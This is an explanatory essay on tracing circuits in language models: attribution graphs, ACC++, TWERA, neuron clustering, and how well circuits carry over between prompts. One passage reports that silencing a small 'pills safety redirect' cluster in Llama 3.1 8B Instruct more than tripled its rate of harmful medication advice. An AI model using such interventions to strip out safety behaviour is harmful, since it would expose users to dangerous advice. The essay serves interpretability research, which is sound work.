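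For example, a feature for the word "Digital" might have an activation of 4.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a feature for "say something starting with D". The edge weight is their product, 2.0. If the other edges into the second feature add up to 1.0, its total input is 3.0, and it activates if its threshold is below that. The edges into any feature add up to its input in this way. Error corrections have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

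Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, most of them unimportant. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of rescaled weights, then

influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct effects, A² covers paths with one node in between, and so on. Suppose a feature supplies 75% of the input to an output token, and a word in the prompt supplies 40% of the input to that feature and 10% of the input to the output token directly. The word's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.40.

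The algorithm then keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and prunes the edges between them in a similar way. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Because the method uses absolute values, pruning can keep a feature that works against the output as easily as one that supports it.

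### The acronym prompt

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to form the acronym from the words.

The graph for this output has three main paths, one for each missing letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the next position. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G in the positions after it. These letter features activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole, partly through a group that promotes "DA" followed by another letter. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. Features for being in the middle of an acronym, and for an acronym that begins with N, also raise the score of "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which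 the graph doesn't cover.

The researchers simplified the graph by grouping features by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treated them as one unit because the differences don't matter on this prompt, where all three contribute the fact that the word begins with D. They also tried automatic ways of grouping features, but none could handle all the cases they needed, so the simplified graph depends partly on their judgement.

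The researchers then tested the account by multiplying the activations of one group of features at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for "DA". Suppressing the feature for the letter A had little effect on the output, and a clear effect appeared only when they multiplied its activation by −5. They attributed this partly to A having a single feature, whereas D has six.

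### Testing the graph

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt rather than to an error correction. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error corrections, averaged across nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. Completeness therefore gives partial credit for paths that can be traced only part of the way back.

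The model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had about the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Pruning lowers the scores. For another acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes.

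A transcoder could score high on either measure and still get the right values by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which the graph's mechanisms are the ones the model uses, and they measure it by changing features in the original model. Shi and colleagues apply a similar standard in their survey when they grade claims about features. The strongest claims on their scale, those that explain the network's computation, require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

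In one test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation size or the weight of its direct edge to the output.

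In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, which is a serious weakness because most of the interesting paths in a graph cross several layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level and have a lot of room for improvement.

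Some of the successful tests are also easier to pass than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a word. Once the attention patterns are frozen, the edge from A to B is a fixed multiplication. The researchers also freeze these patterns in the original model when they intervene, so suppressing A almost automatically lowers B. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct effects as "nearly forced" to be confirmed, and say the real test is whether C and the word's score also change. In the acronym example, the effects on the letter features are direct, while the effect on "DAG" is the real test. For each group, the researchers also chose the range of layers in which the intervention suppressed the output most, which favours a positive result.

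The image experiments could fail more easily. A graph for FLUX explains only one feature at one place in the image and one denoising step. When Mazur and colleagues scale a feature up or down, they use the transcoder only for the MLP layer that contains it. The rest of the model runs normally, including 41 later blocks that their graphs don't cover. They judge the effect by the finished image.

For ten of the experiments, people compared images with and without the intervention and chose from a fixed set of answers to a question. They did not know which image was which. Five of these experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well, and the other five had only one. One experiment tested the model's habit of giving an object its typical colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less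 often than changing the same number of features chosen because they tended to be active together with the target. The second comparison matters most because it suggests that the graph's edges contain information beyond which features were active. A related model gave the same result for colours and a third showed the same tendency, although a vision-language model did all the rating for those two.

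### Tracing without a replacement model

Other methods trace the original network directly. In *Information Flow Routes* (2024), Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita used the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. Their method starts at the prediction and gives each term of the sum a share of the importance based on how close it is to the total. It drops terms whose share is below a threshold and repeats the procedure for the rest. The method needs only one forward pass, with no corrupted prompt or template. But a term can be close to the total even if later layers don't use it, so importance in this sense is weaker than a causal effect.

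ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, asks why each head attended where it did. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is

score = (stream at the receiving token)ᵀ · Ω · (stream at the token it reads from)

where Ω, the query-key matrix, combines the head's query and key weights. A standard piece of linear algebra called singular value decomposition splits Ω into a sum of simple parts. Each part has one direction that it detects at the receiving token and one that it detects at the other token, and it adds to the score when both are present. Earlier research had found that these directions often correspond to meaningful features, so ACC++ treats each one as a possible channel of communication between components.

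To find out what made a head attend to a certain token, ACC++ goes through these steps:

1. Split the stream at the receiving token into what each earlier component wrote there.
2. Split each component's contribution again, into the parts that lie along the head's directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. GPT-2 small has 64 directions per head, so a head in the tenth layer has more than 7,000 candidates.
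3. Estimate how much each candidate raised the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the averaging technique behind EAP-IG.
4. Remove the candidates in order, highest estimate first, and recalculate the attention weight each time. Stop when it falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention. A similar procedure finds the signals at the token the head reads from. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 16 tokens to choose from, that is 2.5/16, or about 0.16. The method uses the attention weight rather than the raw score, because a signal that raises every token's score equally doesn't change where the head attends.

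ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the output, explains the attention of each head among them, and then repeats this for the heads that sent the signals. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal. All the removals are arithmetic on saved values, so the model runs only once.

The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC, an earlier version of the method. The table gives the average circuit sizes on IOI and the share of signals for which an automatic procedure found a fitting description.

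| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, one language model read the 40 passages in which a signal was strongest and wrote a short description. A second model then received 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepted the signal's passages significantly more often than the random ones. This is a fairly low bar. Median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small and 60% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest of the three models has the lowest share of interpretable signals, which is discouraging for using the method on much larger models.

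Explaining a head's attention does not show that the attention affected the output. To test whether it did, the researchers removed ACC++ signals while the models processed IOI sentences. This changed the models' performance substantially, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. The ACC++ removals barely altered the residual stream overall, so it is unlikely that they worked by pushing the models into an abnormal state.

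### One task, several circuits

Because ACC++ is automatic and takes little compute, its developers could trace thousands of IOI sentences separately and compare the results. They generated 3,000 sentences from 15 templates, 100 for each combination of template and name order. The indirect object comes first in half of them, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the subject comes first in the rest, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced every sentence that a model got right and described each circuit as a set of edges together with the directions the edges use. The distance between two circuits is the share of their combined items that appear in only one of them. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits by distance.

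In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters by wording rather than name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated somewhat by name order, but several clusters mixed both orders and different wordings, so the model seems to respond to details of the sentence that neither label captures.

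The descriptions of the signals suggest how GPT-2 small treats the two cases differently. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". One of the name mover heads, number 9 in the tenth layer, detects that signal and copies the name. This can't work for Justin and Daniel, because the right answer is the first name of the pair, so the same head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure and repetition. The head's inputs at the last token point in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

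A circuit averaged over both kinds of sentence would correctly list this head once, as a name mover, but would not show that the head finds the name in two ways. The clusters were also less distinct when the researchers compared circuits only by their components, so much of the variation lies in what the components send to one another.

In Pythia, the trace for the template "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station" includes an additional step because the full sentence contains "to" twice. In this step, a head marks the second "to", apparently to distinguish the one that introduces the recipient. Averaging over all the templates would make this step look like a minor part of the general mechanism, rather than something the model does for sentences with two instances of "to".

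A further experiment ran mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits used mostly the same components in every language, but some signals were language-specific. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits resembled each other more than other pairs did.

All this is good evidence that averaging can hide real differences, at least in small models on a simple task. The explanation of those differences is less certain than the clusters. For the sentences about Jack and Justin, one language model described the signals and another helped reduce the graphs to their main paths, but the clustering doesn't depend on either of them.

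### Do traces rely on counterfactuals anyway?

Supporters of structure that holds across inputs can object that methods for tracing one input still depend on how the network behaves in other cases, which they are supposed to avoid. The virtual weight in an attribution graph describes how much one feature would change if another changed. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by altering features, and ACC++ finds a signal by calculating what the attention would have been without it. The labels on a graph also depend on other inputs, since people work out what a feature means by looking at other texts in which it is active.

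This is largely right. A trace is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervention, which means changing something. Ameisen and colleagues also say that circuit research ultimately aims to find parts and connections that remain valid everywhere, and that their single-prompt graphs fall short of this because they are only valid locally.

But the counterfactuals behind a trace concern only what would have happened on this prompt if something that was present had been weaker or missing. To ask that, a researcher doesn't need a second sentence, a definition of the task or a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. On Woodward's account, counterfactuals like these can explain a single event. The researcher also intervenes after tracing, and can use the trace to see which of millions of possible changes are worth trying.

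A trace also contains information that removing a part can miss. Knocking out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small makes them look unimportant because the backup heads take over. Yet on an ordinary run the name movers write the answer, and a trace of that run attributes it to them. Ameisen and colleagues similarly point out that several mechanisms often contribute to an output in parallel, and that a mechanism the model could have done without may still be part of how it produced the answer.

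## The case that each answers its own question

A trace of the John and Mary sentence shows that the name mover heads wrote "Mary", and a general account shows that the model could have produced the same word without them. Explanatory pluralism is the view that both can correctly explain the same output, because they answer different questions.

### Actual sequences and robust processes

An actual-sequence explanation sets out, in order, the events that led to an outcome. A robust-process explanation shows why the outcome would probably have come about even if those events had gone differently. The philosopher Kim Sterelny drew this distinction in 1996 for evolutionary biology, and Brigandt, in *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields*, illustrates it with the chicken's forelimb. The actual sequence runs from the fins of fish to limbs with digits, then from five digits to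 three and from scales to feathers. A robust-process explanation would show what advantage the three remaining digits gave, and so explain the outcome whichever digit disappeared first. Brigandt stresses that having one explanation does not provide the other, and that the scientist's interests determine which to look for.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Paleobiology* defends the same view for long-term evolutionary trends. Biologists can explain a trend by the forces that acted on each species or by random spreading away from a limit, such as a minimum body size. The paper argues that both explanations are correct for some trends and that neither can replace the other.

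In a network, unlike in evolution, researchers can test robustness directly by silencing a part and running it again.

### What caused this output

Philosophers also distinguish the cause of a particular event from what generally causes events of that type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that structural equations, the rules that make up a causal model, now dominate discussions of both. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use them to define the actual cause of a single event. Their definition applies in retrospect, as when we know what happened in a forest fire and want to know whether arson caused it. The general fact that lightning can cause forest fires is part of the model's background knowledge.

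In an example borrowed from law, two fires approach a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people would say that fire A destroyed the house, although fire B would have destroyed it anyway. A simple test that removes fire A and checks whether the house survives gives the wrong answer.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) sets out a later version of the definition, which Halpern published in 2016. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

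1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. For some set of other variables, if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x would be enough to meet condition 2.

In the example, we can hold fixed the fact that fire B did not burn the house. If we then remove fire A, the house survives, so fire A was a cause. Fire B fails the test because fire A burns the house no matter what we hold fixed.

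In GPT-2 small, the name movers are like fire A and the backup heads are like fire B, so silencing only the name movers understates their role. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that counterfactual interpretability methods miss causes in this way when several would each have been enough to produce the effect. Halpern's definition suggests a better experiment, which is to silence the name movers while holding the backup heads' outputs at their values from the ordinary run. If "Mary" then loses its lead over "John", the name movers were an actual cause of that lead.

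Mueller also warns that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. In a trace's chain of features or heads, B may depend on A and the output on B without the output depending on A, so confirming every link is not enough to confirm the chain.

### Two accounts of the John and Mary sentence

The table compares what a trace of the sentence and an account drawn from thousands of IOI sentences can tell us.

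| Question | Trace of this sentence | Account from many sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads wrote "Mary"? | Identifies them | Identifies the heads that usually write the name |
| Would the model still have preferred "Mary" without the name movers? | No answer | Probably yes, because backup heads usually take over |
| What would the model write if the names were Peter and Anna? | No answer | The name that appears only once |
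| Why is the lead of "Mary" larger here than on most sentences? | Gives each head's contribution here | Gives the usual contributions for comparison |

The last question needs both accounts, but an experiment on this sentence alone would answer the question about removing the name movers. Sterelny's distinction separates what happened from what would have happened anyway, while the distinction between actual and general causes separates one event from many. The two are not quite the same, because an outcome can be robust on a single prompt.

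In the second part of their work, Halpern and Pearl define explanation relative to what the person asking already knows, so how general an explanation has to be depends on how much that person knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person isn't sure of but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the outcome however their other uncertainties turned out. For someone who has the exact sentence and a record of nearly every activation, the fact has to be a cause only in that one case, but someone who knows only that the sentence followed an IOI template needs a fact that would be a cause whatever names filled the slots, such as the repetition of a name.

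### Where the accounts compete

Pluralism works well when two accounts differ only in scope. It can be true both that the S-inhibition heads reduced the name movers' attention to "John" in this sentence and that they have this effect on average.

Other disagreements are real. In the adding network, someone who traced only the input (2, 3, 2) might label the site "x + y". If swaps then show that it holds y + z, the label was wrong on (2, 3, 2) as well. Both the trace and the swaps were used to find what the site represents, so the label can't be defended as the answer to a different question.

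A general claim that covers every case can also conflict with a single trace. "This head always finds the name using the same cue" is false if the head uses another cue on even one sentence, and the ACC++ clusters suggest that one of GPT-2 small's name movers does. A claim about the head's average behaviour could still be true. A paper that refers to "the IOI circuit" may leave readers unsure which kind of claim it is making.

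Some conflicts come from the choice of variables. For Halpern and Pearl, whether C causes E depends on the model, and the answer can differ between closely related models. Suppose a model of the two fires records only whether each fire was burning and whether the house burned down. The fires are then interchangeable, and under Halpern's definition only the two together count as a cause. Similarly, if an account of GPT-2 small combined the name movers and backup heads into one variable, it could not be used to determine which of them wrote "Mary". Halpern and Pearl think people should then debate which model better represents what they care about. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, also treat the choice of variables as part of the problem.

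Traces and general accounts can therefore both be correct, as pluralists claim, but pluralism can't settle a dispute over what a component represents. It also leaves open whether combining traces can produce a general account.

### Virtual weights and interference

One obstacle to combining traces is that features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that promoted the word on some of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder got larger. Two traces can therefore show the same step without sharing a feature.

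A way around this is to start from the one part of the connection between two features that is the same on every prompt, the direct route through the residual stream. For a source feature i and a target feature j, the virtual weight of this route is

V_ij = (sum of i's decoder vectors for the layers from i's up to the one before j's) · (j's encoder vector)

The dot product is large if what i writes points in the direction j reads. The virtual weight in an attribution graph is broader because it also includes routes through the attention heads on the graph's prompt.

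Many large virtual weights mean nothing. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so a feature's output inevitably overlaps with what many unrelated features read. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects what the network does on real text. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

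They tried to remove the interference by taking into account how often features fire together. Their measure is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues chose this weighting because weak activations of a feature often have several unrelated meanings.

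The following invented example has four tokens and a target feature that promotes game names. The target's input is the sum of each source's activation times its virtual weight, and the target is active only if this input is at least 1.5.

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | V | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: "say a game name" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| "Board games" | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
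| "English text" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "Tax law" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| "Game already named" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.0 | 0 |

For "board games", E[a_j a_i] is (4 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 7 and E[a_j] is (4 + 2) / 4 = 1.5, so TWERA is 7 / 1.5 × 0.5, or about 2.3. The "tax law" feature has one of the two largest virtual weights, but its TWERA is 0 because it never fires together with the target. The correction is meant to do this. Without "tax law", the target's input on token 3 would have been only 1.0, so the target would still not have fired.

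The "game already named" feature also gets a TWERA of 0, but here the correction fails, because without this feature the target's input on token 4 would have been 4 and the target would have fired. A feature that always silences another never fires together with it, so TWERA can't distinguish successful suppression from interference. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition poorly.

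They also worry that TWERA depends too much on which features fire together. In the example, the virtual weight of "board games" is five times that of "English text", but its TWERA is only 2.3 times as large, because "English text" is always strongly active. In their data, many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so TWERA does more than remove interference. TWERA also leaves out everything that passes through attention heads.

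Even so, sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable. It kept sensible connections, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated concepts. Another way to avoid interference is to analyze only features active in a small domain, such as addition. Outside such cases, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand.

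### Grouping features by role

Another approach is to group features that do the same job, then describe how the groups interact. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand for each graph, which takes a lot of work and, they say, probably loses information. Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate it with fixed rules in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They start with a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five related sentences, called probes. The researchers then record where each feature in the graph is most active.

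For example, the rules label one feature as promoting "capital" because, on the probes, it always peaks just before that word, whether on "is", "the" or "as". It peaks on "is" in the original prompt, so that prompt alone could suggest that it detects "is". Other features detect a single word, respond to a family of related words, or are active across a phrase that expresses a relationship. Features with the same role and name form a group.

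In Gemma-2 2B's graph for the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The grouped graph had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a handmade version. The handmade version used only 21 features, so the comparison favors the automatic one.

Swapping one state for another is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one city, its state and that state's capital, amplified the groups for another city, state and capital, and checked whether the model switched to the new capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The success rate was 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer, and 4.2% for features chosen by their influence in the graph. On questions about which author created a character, the rates were 77.8% for the groups, 0% for random features and 4.4% for features chosen by influence. When the new capital was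 always Austin, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and handmade target groups for 38.

These are best-case rates, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers also searched for a suitable strength. They searched over strengths for the controls too, so the difference between the methods is more convincing than the 72.8%. In three of the four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the new one. Measuring only whether an intervention broke the original answer would therefore have missed the groups' advantage. The method did less well on companies' founders (41.7%) and painters' first names (18.9%). Birardi and Paulo tested it only on two-step factual questions in one model.

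Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They give each neuron an attribution profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. For two neurons, a is the similarity of their inputs and c the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to 0. Their overall similarity on a prompt is

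similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of 0. ADAG averages each pair's similarity over the prompts whose circuits include both neurons, then clusters the neurons. Language models write a label for each cluster and test how well the label predicts the profile.

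When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given the question about Dallas, silencing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The language models' labels predicted input profiles about as well as an expert's did, and output profiles better. The comparison gave the language models an advantage, because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts at each label.

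Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets the same model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt and grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. They then silenced each cluster or doubled its activations while the model answered the original prompt 50 times. Without these interventions, about 28% of the model's answers were harmful. The correlations in the table measure whether the model tended to give more harmful advice on variants where a cluster contributed more.

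| Cluster label | Correlation | Harmful answers, silenced | Harmful answers, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The two clusters with the strongest correlations behaved as expected. "Pills safety redirect" has only 13 neurons, and silencing them more than tripled the rate of harmful advice, although 21% of the answers were then incoherent. The other clusters show that labels can mislead. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, even though its label suggests that this would make the model less safe. Intervening on a cluster can therefore be useful even when its label and its correlation both suggest the wrong effect.

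### What averaging and grouping lose

ADAG has a limitation similar to TWERA's. It gives two neurons a similarity of 0 if they never appear in the same circuit, so it may separate neurons that have the same function on different prompts. Probe prompting can merge features that respond to different probes, but its four roles are coarse, and Birardi and Paulo say that these roles contain finer structure. Both methods discard the differences between members of a group, and those differences may explain why the model treated one prompt unusually.

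Averaging traces loses information about which steps occur together. As the ACC++ clusters showed, a single average can hide several mechanisms. It can also show a mechanism that doesn't exist. Suppose feature A activates feature B on half the prompts, and B activates feature C only on the other half. The average graph contains a path from A through B to C, although A never affected C. Checking the edges one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each edge is real on some prompts. A researcher would have to change A and check whether C changes.

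## Whether a mechanism found on one input carries over to others

Researchers who look for a circuit on two prompts for the same task often find two different circuits. The network may have used a different mechanism for each prompt, as the ACC++ clusters suggest for IOI, in which case an explanation found on one prompt has little value for the other. Or it may have used the same mechanism both times, and the discovery method picked out different parts of it. An explanation found on one prompt may then hold for both, even though the circuits look different.

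By 2024, tests of the 2022 IOI circuit had given mixed results. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested it on sentences that repeat the indirect object's name as well as the subject's. Both names appear twice in DoubleIO sentences, and the indirect object appears three times in TripleIO sentences. The circuit had been described as suppressing the repeated name, an algorithm that should fail on these sentences. The circuit still worked, with the same components and some additional input edges, so the components carried over better than the description of what they did. In the same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found harmless inputs on which the circuit failed systematically.

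### Three kinds of variance

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They found that EAP-IG can return a substantially different circuit when given a fresh sample of prompts from the same source. Paraphrasing the prompts can also change the circuit dramatically, even when people would say the task is the same.

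Wu and colleagues call these two effects resampling variance and rephrasing variance, and add a third, sample-wise variance, in which a circuit's faithfulness differs greatly from one prompt to another. This variance remains even when every prompt has its own circuit, so averaging over prompts isn't the main cause. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal faithfulness of 1, but with more edges the error rose to about 80. Wu and colleagues found that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the extra response comes from the most important edges. The edges left out of the circuit therefore make up a larger share of the total on prompts with a weak response, which tend to get the worst scores.

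To reduce resampling variance, they propose a new method called conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measures the gradient at each step. The two methods combine the gradients differently:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) · (average gradient)

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activation during the step) · (gradient at the step)

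A simplified version of the counterexample in their proof shows how EAP-IG can rank components in the wrong order. Suppose component A's activation rises by 1, then by 3, then by 1, and the gradients at the three steps are 1, 0 and 1. The middle rise has no effect on the output, so A contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. CEAP gives A a score of 2, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gives it about 3.3. If component B's activation rises by 1 at each step and the gradient is always 1, B contributes 3 and both methods give it 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more.

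Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks components correctly when the output is a simple sum of their effects. Real networks are more complicated, so they also compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models and three tasks. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set, found a circuit for each, and measured every pair's overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. One likely reason is that both methods score edges as if every activation changed with the input, whereas the faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values.

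### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits found with CEAP can still differ when a prompt is rephrased. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a subject-verb agreement task, where the model continues a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

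These templates differ not only in wording but also in where the noun that determines the verb appears. The prompt "The teachers the parent" ends with that noun, "parent". In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun "senators" comes much earlier, so the model has to carry the information that it is plural to the end of the prompt. It would not be surprising if their circuits differed somewhat.

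The results for the other two tasks are less clear. When the task was completing a range of years, the circuits for nine of the templates formed a continuum rather than separate clusters. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits missed the faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total, so comparing them reveals less about how the model does the task.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether a different kind of training would make a model use one circuit for all templates. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained small coding models in which most weights are zero, and these models perform tasks with smaller circuits. The circuits might be smaller because the separate circuits for each template had merged into one. To test this, Wu and colleagues created two tasks in Python. One was to close a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other depended on the difference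 between "else" and "elif".

The template circuits had not merged. In the sparse model closest in performance to an ordinary one, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 on the quotation-mark task, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary model. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both models. Among the sparse models, templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the two unrelated tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same parts for several purposes rather than developing one general algorithm.

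Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.31 still share about 47% of their edges. Chance alone would give about 5%, because each circuit contained roughly 5% of the model's edges. Templates in these models share a good deal of structure, unlike the two groups in GPT-2 small.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless templates and each new one may activate a different circuit. They also doubt that changing a known circuit will reliably control a model on unfamiliar wording. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, instead of letting people decide which prompts belong together.

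### The missing transfer test

Two circuits with low overlap may still compute the same thing. Checking this requires a transfer test, where researchers find a circuit on one set of inputs and see whether it works on another. Wu and colleagues report only one such test, in an appendix, on one pair of prompts. They tried the circuit for the prompt about the senators on the prompt about the teachers, and the reverse. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13. The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

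| | Prompt about senators | Prompt about teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the teachers prompt worked fairly well on the senators prompt. With the senators circuit on the teachers prompt, the model preferred the wrong verb forms. Wu and colleagues describe this as a patch that reversed the intended effect.

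The senators' circuit clearly failed on the teachers prompt, but it may have scored negative because it had no effect, not because it pushed the model the wrong way. During the test, every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the opposite verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the model at its score for the corrupted prompt, which should already be negative if the model handles that prompt correctly. The appendix doesn't report that score. In either case, one pair of prompts chosen to illustrate a danger can't show how often circuits fail to transfer.

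### Changing only how common the words are

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) built their study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, around transfer tests. They kept the task and template fixed and changed only how often the words occur in the model's training data. In their main task, copying, the model receives five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the target.

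The experiment divided the vocabulary into bands by word frequency and used four of them, each with the same number of words and the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the four bands in proportion to how often the words occur. Running the ACDC algorithm on three separate samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. Every circuit was then tested on every condition.

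| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on a new sample. Changing the band lowered the overlap slightly further, and too consistently to be chance. But accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points when a circuit was applied to another condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised for common or rare words but don't work much better on them.

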